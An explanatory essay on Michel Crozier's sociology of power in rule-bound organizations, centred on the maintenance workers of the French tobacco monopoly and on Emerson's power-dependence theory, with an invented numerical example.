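# Control over zones of uncertainty as a source of power in rule-bound organizations

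## What is a zone of uncertainty, and why should it matter in an organization run by rules?

In the sociology of organizations, a zone of uncertainty is a matter that affects other people's work or rewards and whose outcome neither rules nor superiors can fix in advance. The idea is mainly associated with the French sociologist Michel Crozier (1922–2013), who used it to explain how people of low rank can hold power in organizations whose rules exist to prevent it. His best-known case was SEITA, the French state tobacco manufacturer, which he called the Industrial Monopoly. Rules there fixed duties, pay and promotion so closely that nobody should have had personal power over anybody else. Yet the maintenance workers had a good deal of it, because a machine breakdown was the one important event that the rules could not settle.

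### What impersonal rules ought to achieve

An impersonal rule settles a case by general criteria, whoever is involved. A bakery that uses numbered tickets, for example, serves customer 42 after customer 41, whatever the baker thinks of either. French public administration applied the same principle to whole careers. In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of his main book, Crozier describes two rules that dominated most of the administration below the higher executive class. Open competitive examinations governed promotion from one main category of staff to another, and seniority governed jobs, transfers and promotions within each category. Examiners had to ignore a candidate's personality and past work. At the Clerical Agency, Crozier's name for the Paris centre that processed postal cheques, rules also prescribed every operation in a routine job and their order.

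If a supervisor cannot speed up a good worker's promotion, hold back a bad one's, or change the content of the job, her subordinates have little to hope for or fear from her. She can do little more than check that they apply the rules. She is also protected from them, since subordinates whose every task is fixed have no favours to offer her or withhold. Crozier compared such an employee's independence to that of someone who does not work for a wage. The employee has no initiative, but no other individual can interfere with him.

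When no rule covers a decision, a bureaucracy of this kind passes it up to managers far enough away that the people affected cannot put personal pressure on them. Crozier thought this centralization had a serious drawback, because the managers who decide have no first-hand knowledge of the problem, while the staff who have that knowledge lack the authority to act. Still, rules and centralization together look like a fairly complete way to get rid of favouritism and private influence.

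The classic model of a rule-bound organization comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. His "ideal type" of bureaucracy, a deliberately simplified model, combines impersonality, expertise and hierarchy. As Crozier reads him, Weber thought the strength of this arrangement was its predictability, which requires officials to behave in standard ways. Crozier also noted that Weber worried about how much standardization this might impose on people, a worry many of his successors shared while still assuming the model was efficient.

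In Weber's model, a repair crew stands near the bottom of the hierarchy and uses its technical knowledge under orders. The model gives no reason to expect other people in the factory to adjust their conduct to the crew's wishes.

### What the rules leave open

Suppose a restaurant owner has made rules for everything she can. Shifts follow a rota, staff share tips by hours worked, and the menu has set prices. But no rule can guarantee that good fish will arrive in the morning, and without it the cooks have to change the menu and the waiters earn less in tips. The fish supply is therefore a zone of uncertainty.

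Uncertainty gives an employee power only if that employee can make the outcome better or worse for everyone else. One employee, the buyer who knows the traders at the market, can do this with the fish. Rain on a Saturday evening also empties the terrace, but no member of staff can do anything about it.

Power in this sense is a relation between parties. Musselin (2024), in *Michel Crozier*, traces this view to the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that one person has power over another when she can get him to behave as she wishes. The buyer may be able to get the head cook to plan the week's menu around her days off, yet have no influence over the bookkeeper. It therefore makes little sense to ask how powerful she is without specifying over whom and in what matters.

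The fish buyer's power over the cook comes from his dependence on her, meaning how much he stands to lose if she withholds or delays what she provides. A seafood restaurant depends heavily on its fish buyer, while a pizzeria with one tuna dish hardly needs one. Musselin adds that people who depend little on others can risk being unpredictable, and so can make others bargain for their goodwill.

Later researchers on power in organizations used two further terms. Substitutability is how easily someone else could do what a person, group or system does. If the cook can ring a wholesaler and have the same fish by noon, the buyer's power over him largely disappears. Centrality is how many other activities a group's work affects, and how quickly they suffer if it stops. People whose work is central are not always hard to replace. A dishwasher is highly central, because without one the kitchen runs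 out of plates within the hour, but the owner can usually find another by the evening. A good pastry cook is much harder to replace, though her absence affects only the dessert.

In a loosely run restaurant, the owner, the cook and the buyer all have favours to trade, and the fish is one of many things they can bargain with. Strict rules remove most of the others. Crozier used the term "parallel power" for influence that grows around a zone of uncertainty and does not follow the official hierarchy. He held that this power becomes stronger as the remaining uncertainties become fewer. If that is right, an organization that regulates nearly everything makes the little it cannot regulate more valuable to whoever controls it.

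Crozier argued that rules never cover everything, however many an organization writes, and that even in a closely regulated service management relies on cooperation it has to bargain for. He saw evidence of this in the *grève du zèle*, or work-to-rule strike, in which French public employees followed every regulation to the letter and slowed the work until the service was close to paralysis. The strike shows that the rules in these services were not complete enough to leave nothing to bargain over. It does not show that any particular group has special power, since any group whose work matters could in principle use it.

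### Authority, skill and dependence

An organization chart shows authority, the right to give orders that comes with a post. In *Actors and Systems*, a later and more theoretical book, Crozier and the sociologist Erhard Friedberg (1980) complained that many people, including American sociologists, implicitly equate power with established authority. The supervisor described above shows why this is a mistake. She keeps her title and her place in the hierarchy, but she has almost nothing that her subordinates need. *Initiation au management*, Loubaresse's introductory management course, uses the opposite case, Crozier's maintenance workers, to argue that the formal system of authority is not enough to explain how an organization works.

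Rank still brings power where it leaves its holder a real choice about something others care about. Crozier and Friedberg distinguished "objective" uncertainties, such as those in techniques and markets, from "artificial" ones that an organization creates through the distribution of authority, channels of information and legal constraints. A manager who can grant or refuse leave as she sees fit controls an uncertainty that matters to her staff. Once leave goes strictly by seniority, she still signs the form, but she cannot use her signature to bargain.

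Skill is perhaps easier to confuse with power, since the two often go together. Crozier observed that experts were often a privileged group in bureaucracies because nobody could prescribe their work in detail. But he added that the privilege lasts only as long as their task resists rationalization, the process of turning a task that rests on judgement into one that written rules, measurements or machines can settle. A taxi driver who has memorized every street in a city knows just as much after her passengers get navigation on their phones, but they no longer need her knowledge.

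Such power does not always require unusual skill. Crozier reported that many French public agencies had low-ranking employees whose opinion could be decisive in important affairs, because they happened to hold a strategic position in an otherwise over-regulated system. He did not count such cases in the chapter, so the remark is better as an illustration than as evidence of how common they were. It is still enough to distinguish power from rank and skill. To find out whether a repair crew has power, one has to know who loses if the crew is slow to come, how much and how soon they lose, and whether anyone else could do the repair. One cannot learn these things from the crew's grade or technical ability.

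### Crozier's fieldwork and the origin of the book

Crozier trained at HEC, a Paris business school, not as a sociologist, and learned to do research by talking to American trade unionists. In *Genesis of an American Image* (Berry, 1994), the record of a discussion with him, he recalled spending fifteen months in the United States in 1947–48 and speaking to hundreds of people. In *What Is the Role of Intellectuals?* (Crozier and Riveline, 2005), he described the method he learned there as a form of listening in which the interviewer has to imagine that the speaker is always right, and only afterwards steps back to compare different accounts of the same subject.

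Back in France he joined the national research centre, the CNRS. He began studying the postal cheque centre in 1954 and surveying the tobacco factories in 1956, and over the same period he compared six insurance companies. Musselin describes him interviewing people from the lowest to the highest ranks, in different departments, about their work, problems, conflicts and alliances. Early on he sometimes also used questionnaires. He did not set out to test a hypothesis about maintenance workers or any other group.

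Crozier and Friedberg later described the reasoning behind such interviews as a "method of anomalies". The investigator works out what people would do if everything followed the expected logic, compares this with what they actually do, and treats each discrepancy as a sign of a constraint or interest he has not yet understood. Low-ranking workers with a great deal of influence are one such anomaly. One objection is that interviews reveal only what people believe about their situation. Crozier and Friedberg answered that people decide how to act based on how they perceive their constraints, so their perceptions are part of the facts. This seems a good answer for explaining people's behaviour, but it is less convincing for establishing how much power a group has, since colleagues may overrate or underrate it.

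Crozier's statements about the American influence on the theory seem to conflict. He and Friedberg wrote that they had started from the American organization theories of the 1950s, but he told Berry's audience that he had begun his empirical studies without being acquainted with American sociology. Both statements fit Musselin's chronology, in which the fieldwork came first and Crozier only really began to interpret it in the light of research on bureaucracy in 1959–60, during a year at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, near Stanford.

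In that research he found a series of doubts about Weber's model. Robert Merton had argued that the discipline a bureaucracy needs leads officials to treat rules as ends in themselves, and so to adjust badly to the problems in front of them. Philip Selznick had described a similar process at the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American federal development agency, where specialists' outlook narrowed as they became more specialized. Alvin Gouldner came closest to Crozier's interest by showing that supervisors and subordinates could both use a rule as a bargaining tool, since either could insist on it or let it lapse. Crozier thought Gouldner had failed to build on this insight.

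Crozier generally complained that these writers still saw the troubles of bureaucracy as human feeling resisting mechanical discipline. In a passage from his book, reproduced in AcaWiki's *The bureaucratic phenomenon*, he wrote that the early rationalists saw workers only as hands and that the later "human relations" researchers added a heart. Crozier added a head, meaning that a worker "is free to play his own game".

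Crozier drew on James March and Herbert Simon. From Simon he took bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and information settle for a satisfactory option instead of searching for the best one. Crozier and Friedberg also credit March and Simon with the first attempt to treat uncertainty as a resource in bargaining, though in logical rather than sociological terms. Critics have accused Crozier of turning employees into schemers, but Musselin thinks this is a misreading. A "strategy" in Crozier's sense is something the analyst reconstructs from behaviour, and the person who follows it is rarely conscious of it. A group can therefore benefit from other people's dependence without having planned it.

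Crozier arrived at the Center with all his material but nothing written. Stanford University Press persuaded him to write in English, and he completed about a third of the book before returning to France, where he finished it with help. He then rewrote it in French, which he estimated took a year. He and Stanford could not agree on terms, so the English edition went to the University of Chicago Press. Although he wrote the English text first, the French book did not have to wait for the English edition. The Brazilian translation, *O fenômeno burocrático* (1981), gives the French publisher Seuil's copyright date for *Le phénomène bureaucratique* as 1963, and Chicago published *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* in 1964.

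## What did Crozier find in the tobacco factories?

### Plants and interviews

Crozier based his account of the tobacco monopoly on two studies. He and his colleagues first intensively studied three plants in Paris and its suburbs. They then covered about two-thirds of the monopoly's thirty plants more quickly, visiting the factories and holding long, open interviews with managers and sometimes with union representatives. Kuty (1997), in *L’analyse stratégique crozérienne et la nouvelle approche des intérêts*, gives the number of plants as fourteen, but Crozier's book gives it as thirty.

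The intensive study began with a month of open interviews in a plant outside the Paris region. The researchers then observed each of the three Paris plants. They asked a standard set of questions to a sample of production workers, half of the maintenance workers and all of the foremen, and talked more freely with the managers. Crozier's tables cover 129 production workers. He reports about fifty maintenance workers per plant, so half of them across three plants would be roughly 75. Afterwards the researchers discussed the results with representatives of each group.

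Crozier knew that the Paris plants were not typical, since they were close to head office and drew on a different labour market. His wider survey found that the differences were consistent but smaller than people in the Monopoly imagined. The Paris plants applied the rules more strictly and had fewer private arrangements for getting round them, which led to more tension and less cooperation. He therefore treated them as the clearest example of the Monopoly's system. This is reasonable for understanding how the system worked, but the figures from these three plants probably overstate the tension in the Monopoly as a whole.

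### The rules of the shop

A typical plant employed 350 to 400 people, down from a thousand or more before mechanization. Each of its shops had about a dozen maintenance workers and between 60 and 120 production workers. Kuty writes that four-fifths of the production workers were women, but Crozier puts the share at two-thirds. Crozier uses the four-fifths figure for the production workers whom the Monopoly had to hire from lists of people with a legal right to state jobs, such as war widows, war orphans, disabled veterans and retired soldiers. Applicants with a relative already in the Monopoly had priority for the remaining jobs, so even a plant's director could not choose whom to hire.

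The three shop-floor groups entered by separate routes. Maintenance workers had to pass difficult trade tests, foremen had to pass a competitive examination, and production workers could not hope for promotion to either job. Until some time after the Second World War, most foremen were retired non-commissioned officers. The Monopoly then began to require a secondary-school certificate, which Crozier thought might keep out people with the practical industrial experience the Monopoly needed.

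Head office in Paris set the output norm and the pay for every post, usually after long negotiations with the unions. Machine workers received a fixed hourly rate if they produced at least 85% of the norm, automatically lost pay if they produced less, and earned a bonus for every piece above 100%. Kuty points out that the deduction applied whatever the cause, including a breakdown. According to Crozier, the workers controlled their output so well that they never exceeded 100% and almost always reached it. But when asked, 46% said they reached the norm easily and 18% with effort, while 20% said they did not always reach it and 7% said they could not. The deduction seems to have been mostly a threat that people worked to avoid, and not a regular loss of income.

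Seniority determined who worked where. When a post became vacant, even for a day, it went to the most senior volunteer in the same category. If nobody volunteered, the least senior person in the shop had to take it. Union members had won these rules after a long struggle more than fifty years earlier and were still proud of them. Only 20% of production workers rejected seniority as a way to fill posts, compared with 33% of maintenance workers and 70% of foremen.

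The foremen had to operate this system. Each morning a foreman first called the roll and moved people to fill the gaps. Union delegates could challenge any doubtful decision before the assistant director, then in a joint meeting, and finally at head office. The foreman also kept the records of hours, materials and output and made sure the machines had enough tobacco. He had very little power to discipline anyone and no say in how to organize the work.

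The rules also left some room for bargaining. Crozier found that strict seniority was so awkward to apply that people often tacitly agreed not to follow it to the letter, and that these agreements led to bitter disputes when one side did not return the favour. In the main production shops, 35% of the workers were openly discontented with how the plant applied the rules. Crozier described the interpretation of the seniority rules as the one area where production workers had some freedom of manoeuvre. Machine breakdowns were therefore not the only source of uncertainty in the factory, but they were an important cause of the disputes over seniority, because each long stoppage forced the foreman to move people.

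### What happened when a machine stopped

*Les ateliers du Monopole Industriel*, a French teaching case drawing on the sociologist Philippe Bernoux's 1986 summary of the study, gives the best description of a breakdown. Each maintenance worker had sole charge of three machines. He adjusted and maintained them and made small repairs, while large repairs were sent outside the plant. Adjustment was a constant problem, partly because the tobacco varied in quality.

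Suppose one of these machines jams one morning. The woman who runs it may not repair it, because the rules reserve repairs for maintenance workers. If the maintenance man in charge of that machine gets it running again within an hour and a half, under the rules the people who work on it have to make up the lost output by going faster for the rest of the day. If he takes longer, they have to leave the machine. Some go to an annexe to do unattractive work at lower pay, and others move to different machines according to seniority. A worker with little seniority on a machine that is running well may then lose her place to someone from the broken one.

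The length of the repair therefore mattered to many people, and only the maintenance worker could affect it. He also had some freedom in how hard he tried. Head office could set a norm for how many cigarettes a machine should produce, but it had no similar norm for finding an unknown fault. If the maintenance worker said that a repair would take until the afternoon, the women on the machine could not check whether he was right.

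The foreman, who was officially in charge of the shop, could do almost nothing for the production workers. He could not order the maintenance worker to hurry, since maintenance workers reported to the plant's technical engineer. He could not make the repair himself, even if he knew how. The norm was set in Paris, so he could not lower it for the day, and the seniority rules kept him from giving an unlucky worker a good temporary post. Production workers therefore had little reason to seek the foreman's goodwill, but a strong reason to stay on good terms with the maintenance worker.

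The maintenance worker depended on her less than she depended on him. His pay followed seniority even more closely than hers did, and she had no comparable service to withhold from him. She did have some influence through the union.

### What the three groups thought of one another

The relationship between the production workers and their foremen was the calmest in the shop, though it should have been the most difficult if power had followed the organization chart. The two groups were cordial and tolerant with each other, apparently because neither thought the relationship very important. The teaching case mentions one exception, the plant with the youngest and best-trained foremen, where the workers complained about their foremen more and the foremen were less content. These more capable foremen may have tried to do a job that the rules did not allow them to do, though a single plant is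 weak evidence.

Production workers were more critical of the maintenance workers. Only 33% agreed that maintenance workers did what they could to repair a machine quickly. In the main production shops, 45% said that maintenance workers did not have enough work, 59% thought the pay gap between the two groups was too large, and 43% had a favourable view of the maintenance service. Yet three-quarters of the workers in these shops said they got on well with their own maintenance worker. Crozier concluded that the conflict was real but that the women found it hard to admit, especially when a question concerned the man who looked after their own machine.

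This is plausible, but the gap in the table between people's answers about themselves and their answers about their colleagues is weaker evidence for it than it may seem.

| Question | Answer about themselves | Answer about colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Production workers: do you, or your colleagues, get on with the maintenance workers? | 84% yes | 52% yes |
| Maintenance workers: do you, or your colleagues, get on with the production workers? | 84% well or very well | 52% well or very well |
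| Production workers: do you, or your colleagues, reach the output norm easily? | 46% yes | 30% yes |

Maintenance workers had much less to fear from production workers than the other way round, but their answers show exactly the same gap. A smaller gap also appears in the question about output norms, which isn't directly related to repairs. People may simply think that others have worse relationships and working days than they do. Dependence could still have made production workers more cautious, but the gap alone doesn't show that it did.

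The answers about slow repairs are similarly hard to interpret. The women who operated the machines dealt directly with the maintenance workers, and they complained less about slowness than the receivers, who worked alongside the operators but had less contact with the maintenance workers. The operators may have been careful because they had more to lose, or they may have watched more repairs and known how long one takes.

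The maintenance workers' behaviour is better evidence of power. They regarded the production workers as their subordinates and often intervened in their work, although the rules gave them no authority over anyone in production. They also spoke paternalistically of the production workers, as careless people who did not understand machinery or work hard enough. Foremen had much the same opinion, but they were officially the production workers' superiors.

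The hostility between maintenance workers and foremen was open. Nearly half of the maintenance workers said outright that the foremen were incompetent, and they denied that foremen had any importance in the shop. The foremen were more hesitant. A third called the maintenance workers incompetent, but another third would not answer the question. Only 17% of foremen said that maintenance workers interfered with the foremen's authority over production workers, and the others refused to answer or said that it depended.

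Crozier took this embarrassment as a sign of weakness. Some foremen may also have felt unable to judge a fitter's work because they had no technical background. A third of the foremen in three plants may have been only a few men, since a plant of 350 to 400 people, with 60 to 120 production workers in a shop, cannot have had many foremen.

Maintenance workers were happier with their jobs the more aggressive they were towards foremen, while foremen were happier the more they had resigned themselves to their role. Kuty adds that the foremen had low morale and said they would not apply to the Monopoly again. They seem to have understood that they could not win against the maintenance workers.

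These percentages all measure opinions, not how long repairs took or whether a maintenance worker ever kept someone waiting on purpose. Crozier's case for the maintenance workers' power therefore also rests on what they did to protect their position and what happened when somebody challenged it.

### How the maintenance workers kept repairs to themselves

The rules gave maintenance workers the exclusive right to repair machines. Kuty notes that some foremen could have made simple adjustments just as well, which would have saved time, but whenever a foreman tried, the maintenance workers objected vigorously and cited the regulations. An impersonal rule meant to keep everyone's duties separate thus protected the group whose personal goodwill mattered most.

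The maintenance workers also made it hard for anyone else to learn their work. They removed the plans of the machines, so a foreman who wanted to check a diagnosis had no drawing to compare it with. They taught one another their methods on the job, by word of mouth. A new maintenance worker therefore had to learn from the older men and had every reason to stay on good terms with them. Keeping the methods unwritten perhaps made the repairs look more mysterious than they were.

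The maintenance workers' position in the unions also helped them. Three-quarters of the production workers belonged to one of the Monopoly's two unions, and maintenance men held the leading posts in both. A woman in production who wanted to complain about slow repairs would normally have turned to her union, and so to these men. They also dealt with management about the seniority rules she valued, so an open quarrel with them could have hurt her more than losing a few hours of production.

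This also gave the production workers some protection. The maintenance workers could not lead a strong union without them, because they made up most of its members. The maintenance workers sometimes hinted that they might set up their own union, but Kuty observes that they knew this would weaken them as much as the production workers. The production workers, meanwhile, kept up some grumbling. Crozier called this a "moderate aggressiveness" and explained it mainly as a response to management, which the workers suspected of wanting to use new machines as an excuse to reopen old agreements. Kuty thinks it also discouraged the maintenance workers from taking too many liberties.

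Despite their influence, the maintenance workers did not feel secure. They had no official claim to their position in the shop, and production workers and foremen both resented it in different ways. This may explain why they were so aggressive towards the foremen, who had already lost the power struggle.

### The foreman who found the fault

Crozier describes an incident, also reproduced by Kuty, that shows what could happen when a foreman challenged a maintenance worker. The foreman had been in the plant only a few weeks. Unlike most of his colleagues, he had worked in private industry for a long time and knew a good deal about machinery. One day a piece of equipment that his whole shop depended on broke down.

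The maintenance worker responsible for the equipment took out a few parts, checked some connections, and announced that the fault was serious and that production would have to stop until he found the cause. The foreman disliked his tone, and they began to argue. The foreman called him lazy and incompetent, then worked on the equipment himself and found that the fault was much less serious than the maintenance worker had claimed. The cause was a very badly maintained part, and maintaining it was the maintenance worker's own job.

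The foreman thought he now had proof of gross negligence and asked his immediate superior, the section chief, to support a severe punishment. The section chief tried to calm him down and told him to settle the matter with the technical engineer first. But the technical engineer refused to listen and told him that he, like all foremen, had no competence in technical matters. Finally the foreman burst into the director's office. The director listened carefully, thanked him warmly for his zeal, and advised him to drop the matter because there was not enough evidence.

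The director later told the researchers why he thought this was the only rational decision. If he had punished the man, the whole maintenance service would have gone on strike with the technical engineer's support, and it could easily have paralysed the plant. Head office would probably have abandoned him rather than fight the unions over such a small and ambiguous affair, and he would then have lost face completely. He knew that his decision would discourage one of the few foremen who could have done the plant some good, and the foreman soon left the Monopoly. The director was still glad that he had no assistant director at the time, because a young man in that post would probably have taken up the case and made things worse.

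The foreman in this story had the technical skill that most foremen lacked. He found the fault and apparently showed that the maintenance worker was wrong, but he gained nothing by it. To have power in the shop, a person needed technical knowledge, the right to use it, and the support of people whom the director was afraid to offend.

The source of the maintenance worker's own power is less clear from the incident. The director feared a strike by people nobody else could replace, and here control of repairs certainly mattered. But he also feared that head office would give in to the unions, and that fear might have protected a popular production worker just as well. The explanation comes from the director himself, who had good reason to present a retreat as the only sensible choice, so he may have overestimated the risk. Even so, his belief in it was enough to protect the maintenance worker.

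### The technical engineer and the assistant director

Crozier found much the same conflict among the managers. Each plant had a director and, usually, an assistant director responsible for production. Both were graduates of the École Polytechnique, France's most prestigious engineering school. An assistant director was generally between 25 and 40, and moved between plants two or three times before becoming a director. The technical engineer, who ran maintenance, came from a less prestigious school. He often spent almost his entire career in one plant and had practically no chance of becoming its director.

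The assistant director clearly outranked the technical engineer on paper but had trouble giving him orders. The Monopoly had made most production work routine, and maintenance was the main thing that could still go wrong. Any important change the assistant director wanted to make in production would affect the machines, so the engineer could obstruct it if he disagreed. The assistant director could not easily tell whether a technical objection was genuine, because maintenance depended on practical tricks that he had never learned and that the engineer took care not to teach him. Crozier thought the assistant director could only cooperate, largely on the engineer's terms, or keep up a permanent quarrel in which neither man achieved much. The director was supposed to settle such disputes, but he could do little about this one.

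The technical engineers loved their work, complained that they had too much of it, and considered themselves indispensable. They scorned the Polytechnique graduates and kept careful count of their mistakes. Most of them were strikingly alike across France, although many had met only two or three of their colleagues. That makes a shared culture an unlikely explanation, and Crozier attributed the likeness to their similar situation. The assistant directors were equally irritated. Some wondered whether the plants needed technical engineers at all and suggested replacing them with foremen.

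The maintenance workers complained about the technical engineer, an authoritarian superior who would have liked to assign them to jobs himself instead of following seniority. But they knew he would support them completely against anyone outside the service, as he had done with the foreman. Both sides put up with a good deal because they needed each other in the plant's larger conflicts.

A few technical engineers could not stand the strain of constant conflict and let the assistant director dominate them. They still liked their work, but they became more passive and lost some of their hold over the maintenance workers. Crozier considered these cases unusual. These men controlled maintenance just as their colleagues did but had less power, which shows that a technical engineer also had to be willing to use the advantage that control of repairs gave him.

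Despite having the highest rank, the directors were in some ways the most frustrated people in the factory. They could not choose their staff or place them where they wanted. Crozier compared them to judges who applied a law they had not made. Some devoted themselves to outside interests such as teaching or writing books. Others persuaded themselves that they had freely chosen whatever the system required of them. The contented directors had a plant to modernize or reorganize, and so had real decisions to make. This fits Crozier's idea that people gain influence where the rules do not dictate what to do, although job satisfaction is not the same as power.

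### Repairs, union office and gender

In the English introduction to his book, Crozier called his approach "clinical" and wrote that such findings are directly valid only for the organization under study. The theory of power he built from them needs further support. Even within the Monopoly, it is hard to tell how much of the maintenance workers' power came from their control of repairs.

The men who repaired the machines also led the unions. They were the most skilled and among the best-paid workers in the shop, and most of the people who depended on them were women. Any of these facts could have given them influence. Crozier described the Monopoly as a kind of natural experiment because it was sheltered from most outside pressures, which made its internal relations easier to see. But every plant reserved repairs for maintenance workers, so there was no plant with a different arrangement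 to compare them with.

The unions are the most serious alternative explanation. *Laisser du temps au temps* (Vanuxem and Peaucelle, 2001) reports the notes of Henri Fayol, a mining executive and pioneer of management theory who inspected the tobacco factories for a government commission in the 1920s. He recorded many incidents in which an engineer punished a worker, the union mobilized the whole factory and appealed to members of parliament, and the minister reduced the penalty. He did not suggest that this happened only with maintenance workers. One manager told him that engineers spent nine-tenths of their time in discussions with the unions. If punishing any worker was already so hard in the 1920s, the director in Crozier's story may have retreated mainly because he faced a union, and only partly because the men could repair machines.

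However, union strength does not explain everything Crozier observed. The production workers belonged to the same unions, yet they did not treat the maintenance workers as subordinates or interfere in their work. This difference might partly be because the maintenance workers led the unions. But the rules on repairs and output would have made a woman's working day depend on how quickly one particular man repaired her machine, whoever led the unions.

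The role of gender is harder to assess, because skilled men in French factories of the 1950s may well have patronized women on the machines whether or not they controlled anything important. About a third of the production workers were men, so it would help to compare how maintenance workers treated men and women who were equally dependent on them. The conflict between the technical engineer and the assistant director offers some indirect evidence, since it followed a similar pattern and Crozier did not explain it by gender. But the case is not fully independent, because the technical engineer could count on support from the maintenance workers and, through them, the unions.

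Paul Vanuxem, an engineer who had worked in the tobacco factories before the First World War, described a case that involved neither breakdowns nor maintenance workers. One group of women made the inner part of cigars and another group wrapped them. Management did not check the first group's work individually. When it hired new, less careful workers, the share of defective pieces rose from 3% to 13 or 14%, and the wrappers lost time sorting them out. The director had a system of individual checks ready but did not introduce it until the wrappers and their union demanded a solution. The first group then accepted the checks in return for a 3% rise in their piece rate.

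Jean-Louis Peaucelle, who published the story with a commentary, sees the defects as a zone of uncertainty of the kind Crozier described. They show that one group could, without any special technical skill, make another group's work harder through a matter the rules had left open. But there is no sign that the cigar makers used the defects to make the wrappers do what they wanted. The maintenance workers did have that kind of influence, and they also had skill, union office and the exclusive right to repair machines. To find out how much each of these contributed, one would have to study factories where maintenance workers controlled repairs but did not lead the union, and others where they led the union but anyone competent could repair a machine.

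## How does control of an uncertainty turn into power?

According to Crozier's theory, the maintenance workers' control of repairs should have brought them influence even if they had not led the unions, because other people needed their cooperation and could not take it for granted. The same reasoning applies to anyone in that position, whether or not their work involves machines.

### From freedom of action to power

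The theory begins with a premise about people, which is that they always find some margin of freedom within the constraints on their behaviour. An essay in the French review La Vie des idées calls this probably the most central premise in Crozier's work. The rest of the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People who work together need to know what the others will do, so an organization has to get a good deal of regular behaviour from its members.
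2. If rules fix everything a person does, other people can count on her work however they treat her. She has nothing to bargain with.
3. If she can do the work sooner or later, well or badly, and others need it, they have a reason to treat her well. Her freedom has become power over them.
4. She therefore gains by keeping her own conduct open, and the others gain by pinning it down.
5. Rules and centralized decisions can pin down most conduct in an organization, but never all of it. Parallel power grows around what remains.

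If people gain by keeping their conduct unpredictable, this explains much behaviour that otherwise looks merely awkward. A class handout on the French teaching site Cahier de Prépa reproduces a passage in which Crozier describes an irresistible tendency to make oneself indispensable and to keep private arrangements secret. He wrote that people try to keep the basis of their power uncertain and out of others' reach, and that groups promote their own kind of expertise at the expense of the whole organization. "Irresistible" is surely too strong, since a few of the technical engineers he studied gave up the struggle although they controlled maintenance as fully as their colleagues did.

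People can even bargain with their obedience. Crozier observed that subordinates tacitly agree to go along with management and then use their conformity to constrain it. His example was the old-fashioned clerk who followed his instructions exactly and ignored the case in front of him. Earlier sociologists had attributed this to the clerk's training. Crozier thought the clerk was also protecting himself, because a superior could punish him harshly for an error but not for doing as he was told.

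Predictable conduct can also give people power, which complicates this argument. In the passage on Cahier de Prépa, a person's power depends on how unpredictable her conduct is, and *Power and Uncertainty in Organization* (2000), a reprinted essay on power in bureaucracies, likewise contrasts power with the predictable stimulus-response relationships that social psychologists liked to study. But the factory director refused to punish a negligent maintenance worker because he felt sure that the whole maintenance service would strike. The maintenance workers had power over him because he could predict their reaction.

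The maintenance workers could choose to strike if the director punished their colleague and to keep working if he did not. It therefore seems better to read Crozier as saying that a powerful party needs some conduct that rules do not fix and that can depend on how others treat that party. Others may be able to predict this conduct quite accurately. Real unpredictability still helps in one way, because nobody can prove that a slow repair was deliberate without knowing how long it should have taken.

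### How much power does dependence give?

Crozier's argument explains why a repairer has some power over the people who need him, but not how much. The American sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, gave definitions that help with this. He defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome. B's dependence on A increases with how much B wants something that A can provide, and decreases as it becomes easier for B to get it elsewhere. Emerson then set the two equal:

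P(A over B) = D(B on A)

where P is power and D is dependence. The same equation holds in the other direction, since A usually needs something from B as well. A's "power advantage" is the difference between the two, P(A over B) − P(B over A), and it can be negative.

Emerson illustrated this with two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with. They depend on each other equally and will probably take turns choosing the game. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B. Emerson expected that A would gradually come to dominate B. The balance changes only because A now needs B less, since A is no better a playmate than before and B is no keener to play.

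Crozier and Friedberg describe a similar change in the Catholic Church. Bishops lost much of their power over parish priests once priests could leave the institution without suffering the traditional penalties. They thought people often attribute such changes to a decline in traditional values when the new alternatives came first.

On Emerson's view, two people who depend heavily on each other may also each have a great deal of control over what the other does, although neither has an advantage. This distinction between power and power advantage matters for Crozier's claims about strict rules.

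Emerson also asked why some roles earn more esteem than others. A baseball team may value its pitcher above its centre fielder because pitching matters more to the result, or because good pitchers are harder to find. He suggested that scarcity is decisive, but did not test this. If he is right, a repair crew's power comes more from the lack of anyone else who can mend the machines than from the machines' importance. He also reported two experiments in which members of small groups conformed more when they had more invested in the group and less when other groups accepted them. These results support his account of dependence, but conforming to a group is quite different from doing favours for a mechanic.

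Emerson's equation needs an addition from Crozier: a party has power only if others depend on it and it has some discretion. Emerson assumed that each party can grant or deny what the other wants, but a rule can take away that choice without changing the other's need. For example, a production worker would lose a month's wages if the pay clerk did nothing, so she seems to depend on him heavily. But if he has to pay everyone on the last day of the month and has no say in the amount, he cannot offer her anything or credibly threaten her.

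Power in Emerson's sense is also hard to observe, because it shows only when A asks for something that B would rather not do. Crozier and Friedberg tried to solve this problem by treating people's attitudes as signs of their bargaining position. In a study of six Paris insurance companies between 1956 and 1958, policy writers, at the top of the office hierarchy, were the most likely to find their work interesting and the most likely to be dissatisfied with their situation. Employees at the bottom, on very low pay, were the most likely to find the work dull and to say they were satisfied.

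Crozier and Friedberg's explanation was that the lowest-ranking employees felt too threatened to complain, while the policy writers could use the importance of their work to ask for better conditions. But the companies also gave the lowest-ranking group fairly quiet working conditions, so these employees might have been satisfied rather than calculating that it was safer not to complain. Attitudes seem useful for identifying who has power but poorly suited to measuring how much they have.

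### Do strict rules make the remaining power greater?

Crozier went further, claiming that in organizations that regulate nearly everything, "parallel power increases in direct ratio to its rarity". He also claimed that experts become more independent as the organization around them becomes more narrowly regulated, as long as nobody can reduce the experts' own work to rules.

An invented example shows what these claims might mean. Suppose a factory has five groups of workers. Each handles one matter that no rule covers, and by handling it badly can make each of the other groups lose 4 hours of output a week. Any two groups can do each other the same harm, so neither has a power advantage over the other (4 − 4 = 0).

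Management then writes rules that settle four of the five matters, so the four groups that handled them can no longer make anyone lose time. The fifth group can still make each of them lose 4 hours, so its advantage over each is now 4 − 0 = 4 hours, even though it has learned nothing new and taken no action.

The table shows the position of any group whose own matter is still open as management settles the others one by one. It adds up that group's relations with the other four groups.

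| Matters still open | Hours it can cost the others | Hours the others can cost it | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The group's relative position improves as open matters become rarer. But its power in Emerson's sense stays the same, because it can always make the others lose 16 hours. The whole gain comes from the others losing any means to hurt it in return. The example therefore supports Crozier's claim about independence more directly than his claim about power.

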